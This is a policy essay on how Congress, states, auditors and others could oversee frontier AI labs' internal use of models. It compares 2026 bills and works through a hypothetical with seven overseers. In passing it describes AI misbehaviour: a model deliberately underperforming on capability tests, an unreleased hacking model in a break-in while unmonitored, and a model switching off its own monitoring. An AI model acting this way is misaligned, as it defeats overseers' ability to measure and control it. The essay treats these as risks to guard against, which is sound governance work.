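Under U.S. covert action law, a president who has signed a finding must also report any "significant undertaking" that follows from it. The U.S. Code lists factors for deciding whether an undertaking is significant, and several of them have plausible equivalents in an AI lab.

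| Factor in covert action law | Possible trigger in a lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk of loss of life | Tests show that the system could greatly help someone build a weapon or attack infrastructure | The lab may design the tests, and the system may do badly on purpose |
| Expanded authority for research, development or operations | Staff let the system start training runs, reach the internet or act without human approval | Permissions change constantly, so overseers could get too many notices |
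| Significant spending | A project passes a set amount of computing power | A lab can split a project up or find a more efficient method |
| Serious diplomatic damage if the activity became known | The system acts against a foreign government or other outside computers | The lab may find out only afterwards |

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of any proposed trigger for notifying overseers. If labs had to give notice whenever they ran a highly capable hacking model without its usual monitoring, overseers would have been notified before anything went wrong. A requirement tied to planned releases would not have covered this case. But labs routinely remove safeguards for research, and an overseer who received fifty notices a week would soon stop reading them.

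One solution is for the lab to keep a current register of its internal systems, their permissions and the people in charge of them, which overseers could consult at any time. The lab would send individual notices only for a few serious changes. Patel describes a similar approach to the government's own AI, an October 2024 memorandum that told agencies to compile annual inventories of national security systems with a high impact on rights and safety. A lab would have to update its register far more often.

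The notices would also need a signature, most obviously from the chief executive or a named deputy, just as the chief executives of listed American companies already certify their financial reports. The requirement would help even though a chief executive who meant to misuse a system would be unlikely to sign a truthful notice. Engineers who found the system running without a notice could report a clear violation instead of a vague suspicion.

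Covert action law's ban on operations intended to influence American politics would transfer badly to AI labs. Deeks suggests a similar ban for high-risk government AI that would also cover uses likely to have that effect. But companies, unlike intelligence agencies, may lawfully lobby and campaign, and banning a lab from using its own AI for politics would probably violate the First Amendment. Congress might instead have to require labs to give notice when they use an unreleased system for political purposes.

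### Staff, tools and speed

Even if Congress solved all the legal problems, overseers would still have to make sense of what they saw. The Senate staff who investigated the CIA's interrogations could learn what had happened by reading cables, but a lab's files show a model's abilities only if somebody has tested for them. Overseers therefore need staff who can design their own tests.

In Just Security, Deeks suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence whose permanent staff would serve as an in-house think tank. Patel asks whether members and their staff could evaluate detailed information about AI systems even if they received it. A few dozen well-paid engineers could probably do a great deal, since they would need to test only the most dangerous abilities. Recruiting them would be hard because labs pay so well. Many would also come from the labs or hope to work there later, which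 could make them as sympathetic to the industry as the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was to nuclear power.

If these engineers worked on the lab's premises, they would not have to buy the hardware that a large model needs. But the lab would control the equipment, as the CIA did when its employees searched the Senate's files. The engineers would need an agreement protecting their notes and a way to confirm that they were testing the same model the lab's staff used. They could compare the model's identifying records with the logs of ordinary internal work, and ask without warning to switch to a live copy.

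AI tools could help overseers handle the volume of material. A model could search millions of log entries and flag each time an agent used a password it had not been given. But the best models come from the labs, and a lab could train its model to overlook evidence against the lab. Overseers would be safer using a competitor's model, or one they could run on their own computers. They could also plant violations in a copy of the logs and count how many the tool found.

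Speed is harder to deal with, because a system could come into use and change considerably between two of California's quarterly reports. Just Security mentions the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour reports as another possible model for AI. That deadline is reasonable for telling overseers that a lab has started using a dangerous system, but too slow to stop an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

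Only automatic monitoring inside the lab could have reacted in time. An outside overseer could usefully check before each dangerous experiment that the monitoring was on.

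## Designs for distributed oversight of AI labs

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three serious bills to regulate frontier AI labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The government would learn much more about the labs than it did in 2026, but much of the information would go first to officials the president can dismiss.

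### Three bills

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who examines models | Government evaluators inside the labs | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
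| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | A lab needs approval before releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Effect on stronger state laws | Leaves them in force | Leaves them in force | Leaves them in force |

An independent verification organization is a private body, licensed by government, that audits AI developers.

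The SAFE AI Act comes closest to overseeing internal deployment, because evaluators would test a model before either the lab's staff or its customers could use it. That should cover prototypes that a lab never intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. But a lab might argue that measuring a prototype's hacking ability, as OpenAI was doing, doesn't count as deployment.

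The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a lab's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue, and a court could order the lab to hand over internal records even if the Commerce Department had no interest in them.

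In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The document also promises due process. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If the evaluators are among those measures, the secretary would gain the power to halt models about a year and a half before the government had its own people in the labs to judge whether the models were dangerous.

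Schiff, who once chaired the House intelligence committee, called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act relies on private auditors and a licence for each release. The licence is a strong control over products, but a lab doesn't need one for a model it keeps for its own research. The auditors would therefore have to do most of the oversight of internal deployment.

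Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in July. That version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called an earlier, broader draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum and added self-improving AI systems to the risks it covers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

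The July version is the most useful for seeing how reports would travel. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes this procedure:

1. A large developer publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover how it decides whether to use a model internally.
2. It reports safety incidents and catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. State attorneys general can opt in to receive reports.
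3. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, hires an independent verification organization. The auditors can see unredacted records at any time.
4. Auditors who conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
5. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a fresh finding of danger.
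6. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Congress receives each order and a report every six months on how the secretary has used the power.

### When Commerce does nothing

This procedure does more to protect a lab from a Commerce Secretary who intervenes too readily than to protect the public when the secretary fails to act. If auditors report an imminent danger and the secretary ignores them, there is no order to send to Congress, and the bill lets only the developer go to court. The six-monthly report might mention the auditors' warning, but that could be months too late. State attorneys general who had opted in would be the outsiders most likely to learn of the warning, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for sending them some of the auditors' referrals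 as well as the labs' reports.

The July bill also made the secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage improvised measures like the export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June. It would also mean that nobody else in the executive branch could act on those grounds if the secretary was protecting a lab.

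The secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, so senators could not ask for commitments at a confirmation hearing. The under secretary could raise the size thresholds that determine which labs the law covers, but not lower them. An increase would require a published rule and could not take effect for at least 180 days, which would give opponents time to notice if it would exempt a favoured lab.

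Trahan's summary of the July bill includes no special role for inspectors general and no removal protection for the under secretary. The Commerce Department's existing inspector general could still audit the new office, but the president can dismiss that official too. Courts might strike down removal protection for the under secretary anyway, because the job involves making rules and licensing auditors.

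Moving the power to another department would not solve this. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns, but that department's secretary also serves at the president's pleasure. An older bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would at least set up a federal testing programme with Congress as a main audience. The results are meant to give legislators the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" they need for oversight.

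The easiest way to improve any of these bills would be to send Congress and the states every notice and auditor's warning at the same time as Commerce receives it. Commerce could keep its emergency power, but it would no longer decide who heard about the danger.

### Auditors whom the labs choose and pay

Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own auditors from the licensed organizations. Supporters of private auditing argue that the government cannot run the necessary tests because nobody has invented them yet. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would guarantee access and could attract money and talent to the field. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the bill,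 wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases.

Another advantage of private auditors, which their supporters seldom mention, is that the president cannot dismiss them. A White House that controlled CAISI would still have to deal with an outside organization whose staff had read the same logs.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. A private auditor that lost one lab might lose a fifth of its market, which gives it a strong reason to be agreeable even if everyone involved is honest.

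Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard it is for contract terms to make evaluators independent of the labs that pay them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". But a lab that disliked the results could still hire a different evaluator the next year. Anthropic called the draft's policies sensible, while Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

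There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing who picks and pays the auditor can make audits more truthful. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had other technicians recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The improvement might be smaller for AI, because a judgment about a model's hidden abilities is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but I still expect it to be worth having.

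The July bill would require auditors to disclose their funding and demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and Congress's Comptroller General would report on that independence each year. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended a remedy that the lab ignored, which gives auditors a good reason to put bad news in writing. But the under secretary would grant and revoke the licences, so auditors who annoyed the administration could lose them.

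*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics also attack evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had signed a November statement against Anthropic, said that numerous safety groups privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. He was hardly neutral, and the groups are anonymous, but auditors who hope to work with a lab later could feel the same pressure.

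Assigning auditors by lottery, paying them from a levy on all the labs and rotating them every few years would remove much of a lab's influence over its auditors. These measures would not create enough qualified auditors, however, and for the first few years a lottery might have only three or four candidates.

### Proposals from outside Congress

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a broad group of organizations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked for mandatory independent audits, more scrutiny of models before internal deployment, and freedom for states to go further than federal law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). These requests fit the new bills fairly well. Other proposals would give information about the labs to people who, under the bills, would mostly have to rely on the Commerce Department for it.

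Congress could hire its own engineers. It had an Office of Technology Assessment, supervised by a board with equal numbers from each party, from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. A similar office could test models in the labs and brief members of either party. Congress could stop funding this office too, so it should provide several years of money at a time. OpenAI's policy proposals rely on CAISI to check models before release, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Congress would have the same problem if it had to borrow CAISI's staff.

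States could build technical teams too. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended independent monitors in labs, emergency shutdown orders and state power to "cap" AI systems' self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators on the recommendations starting in January, Hashim and colleagues report. The president cannot dismiss California's officials, but the labs may have more influence over them, since the state depends heavily on taxes from wealthy residents and Anthropic alone was valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. A state without large labs would be a useful partner.

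After an accident, independent investigators could find out what happened. METR and Redwood Research were able to do this for the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI agreed. A permanent body would need the right to preserve logs and interview staff without the lab's permission. The National Transportation Safety Board does comparable work after plane crashes. It publishes causes and recommendations but leaves enforcement to others, which makes it easier for airlines and pilots to cooperate. Investigators of AI accidents should also be able to examine near misses, because a model that almost escapes a test may have the same fault as one that does escape.

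Labs could make confidential quarterly disclosures about automated AI research, which could cover much that incident reports would miss. Every lab would report how much research its AI systems complete without help, how much computing power they control, how much of their work people check, and how much faster the lab is progressing because of them. Several overseers could then compare labs and notice sudden jumps. The figures would need common definitions, because otherwise a lab could make its numbers look reassuring by changing what it counted as a completed task. Labs should report any large change immediately.

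A single national AI project would need stricter rules, because there would be no rival labs to compare it with and the government would be both developer and overseer. The AI-enabled coups report recommends putting such a project under several public bodies. One could be a board with members from both parties serving staggered terms. Any two members should be able to demand records or a test, and each should be able to brief the congressional committees alone. If vacancies left the board without members from both parties, the project would have to pause its most dangerous work, which would give a president who wanted the project to continue a reason to fill the seats.

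Because of the constitutional limits on such boards, this one should only inspect and report, and the pause should be written into the law that funds the project.

### An illustration: one model and seven overseers

The following example uses an imaginary lab and invented dates and numbers. It combines parts of the bills with some of the changes suggested above, and no existing bill contains the whole design.

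On day 1, a lab's unreleased model breaks into a well-defended imitation of a power company's network without human help. This puts the model past a danger threshold set by law. The lab does not plan to sell the model, but from day 10 it wants 300 researchers to use the model to write code and start training runs for its successor. The law allows this only if automatic monitoring stays on and a person approves every training run. The chief executive must sign a notice describing the model, its permissions and its purpose, and the lab must send the notice to every recipient at the same time.

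| Overseer | What it learns | By when | From whom | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce evaluators in the lab | What the model can do, from their own tests | Day 9 | The model and the lab's staff | Advise the Commerce Secretary to suspend it |
| Auditor drawn by lottery | Who uses the model, and for what | From day 2, continuously | The lab's logs | Warn all the other overseers of imminent danger within 72 hours |
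| Safety committee of the lab's board | Test results and the plan for internal use | Day 9 | Managers and the auditor | Refuse to allow the use |
| Chair and senior minority member of each responsible congressional committee | The signed notice, then their engineers' findings | Day 10 for the notice, day 14 for the findings | The lab and Congress's own engineers | Question the lab; a chair may also seek a subpoena |
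| State attorneys general who opt in | The notice, without details that would help a hacker | Day 10 | The lab and the auditor | Sue if the lab breaks the law |
| Commerce Department's inspector general | Whether officials ignored or altered test results | Day 10, then on request | The department's records and the auditor's warnings | Investigate officials and report to Congress |
| Federal judge | Sealed evidence | Within days of a case | Both sides and the court's technical expert | Preserve logs, enforce the rules or lift a suspension |

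The senior minority members can send the engineers into the lab without the chairs' consent, which matters in several of the failures below. The next table leaves out the judge because a judge would learn about the model only if somebody brought a case.

| Overseer | White House controls the testing agency | Lab misreports | One party holds the presidency and both chambers | Lab and White House act together |
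|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce evaluators | Know, but may have to stay silent | Know if they tested the real model | Know, but may have to stay silent | Know at most part, and may have to stay silent |
| Auditor | Knows | Knows from the logs | Knows | Knows until it loses its licence |
| Board's safety committee | Knows | Learns from the auditor | Knows | Learns from the auditor |
| Congressional leaders on the committees | Know | Learn from their engineers or the auditor | Know, but the majority may not act | Learn from their engineers or the auditor |
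| State attorneys general | Know | Learn from the auditor | Know | Learn from the auditor, unless secrecy rules prevent it |
| Inspector general | Knows until dismissed | Probably does not know | Knows until dismissed | Knows little, and only until dismissed |

**The White House controls the testing agency.** The evaluators find that the model can also switch off its own monitoring, and their superiors suppress the result. The auditor and Congress's engineers can still discover the problem because neither depends on Commerce for access. But the country has lost the secretary's emergency order, its quickest way to stop the model. The lab's board could step in, or a state attorney general could ask a judge to enforce the monitoring rule.

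That last option exists only because the hypothetical law contains a binding rule. A law that only required labs to publish and follow their own plans would give the judge much less to enforce. The White House could also abuse its control by suspending a safe model to punish the lab. The lab would then sue, and the auditor's records would help the judge decide who was telling the truth.

**The lab misreports.** The signed notice omits that the model can reach the internet, so everyone who has read only the notice is misinformed, including the leaders of both parties. Congress's engineers could check the notice against a random sample of sessions from the logs. If the model uses the internet in 2 per cent of sessions, a sample of 50 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 200 raises the chance to about 98 per cent.

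The sample is no help if the lab has altered the logs or left the model out of them. Overseers would then need evidence from another source, such as records of the data centre's electricity and computing use, or an employee willing to talk. Employees should be able to contact any of the overseers, so that a worker who distrusts Commerce can go to a state or to Congress.

In one scenario, a single party holds the presidency and both chambers, and the committee chairs have received the notice but do not want to embarrass their president. The senior minority members know as much as the chairs and can send in the congressional engineers, though they cannot issue a subpoena. If they find a serious abuse, they can speak about it in Congress, at some risk to their careers. State attorneys general from the other party have a motive to pursue the case and the power to sue. The majority could retaliate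 by cutting the engineers' budget, but multi-year funding would delay the effect.

**The lab and the White House act together.** Suppose the president's circle secretly uses the model to plan how to stay in power, and the lab's chief executive helps. The lab sends a false notice, and Commerce confirms that everything is in order. Nobody at the lab's headquarters wants to sue. The president fires the inspector general and classifies the project, so the states can no longer get details.

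The auditor and Congress's engineers are now the only outsiders who can inspect the lab's records directly. The administration could remove the auditor by revoking its licence. A law requiring a judge's approval for revocation would at least give the auditor time to send Congress its findings. The same law should say that no secrecy order can keep the notice or the records from the senior minority members.

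If one party also controls Congress, those minority members may be the last officials with both the knowledge and a reason to use it. They could alert the public and the courts but could not stop the model themselves. The design makes a secret conspiracy much harder, but it can't guarantee that anyone will defeat one that becomes public.

The board and the states also depend too much on a single overseer, the auditor, because it is the main way they learn the truth when the lab misreports. A second auditor would help only if it collected its own evidence and did not depend on the same official for its licence.

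### The price of seven overseers

Suppose 60 outsiders learn about the model under the new arrangement, and each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, as in the earlier examples. The outsiders add little to the risk if 300 researchers already use the model. But if only 20 executives and engineers knew before, the chance of a leak within a year rises from about 18 to 55 per cent.

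Telling overseers about a project reduces secrecy the most when very few people already know about it. A small group could also misuse a model most easily in such a project, so a lab should limit what it reveals about its training methods instead of limiting the number of overseers.

The review in the example delays internal use by nine days. That is tolerable for one model, but a lab that made 20 such models a year and reviewed them one after another would wait 180 days. The law could let small updates proceed under an existing review and require a new one only for a large gain in ability or a new permission. Labs would then argue about what counted as small. I would let the evaluators decide quickly and give their reasons to the other overseers, so that nobody could secretly let a dangerous model skip a new review.

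If those 60 people worked full time on one lab at $500,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the average yearly AI spending of a lab at the July FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers. Finding the people would be a bigger problem than paying them, and so would the hours the lab's engineers would spend answering the same questions.

Overseers could save some time by sharing one set of raw logs, as long as at least one overseer also collects records directly from the computers that run the model.
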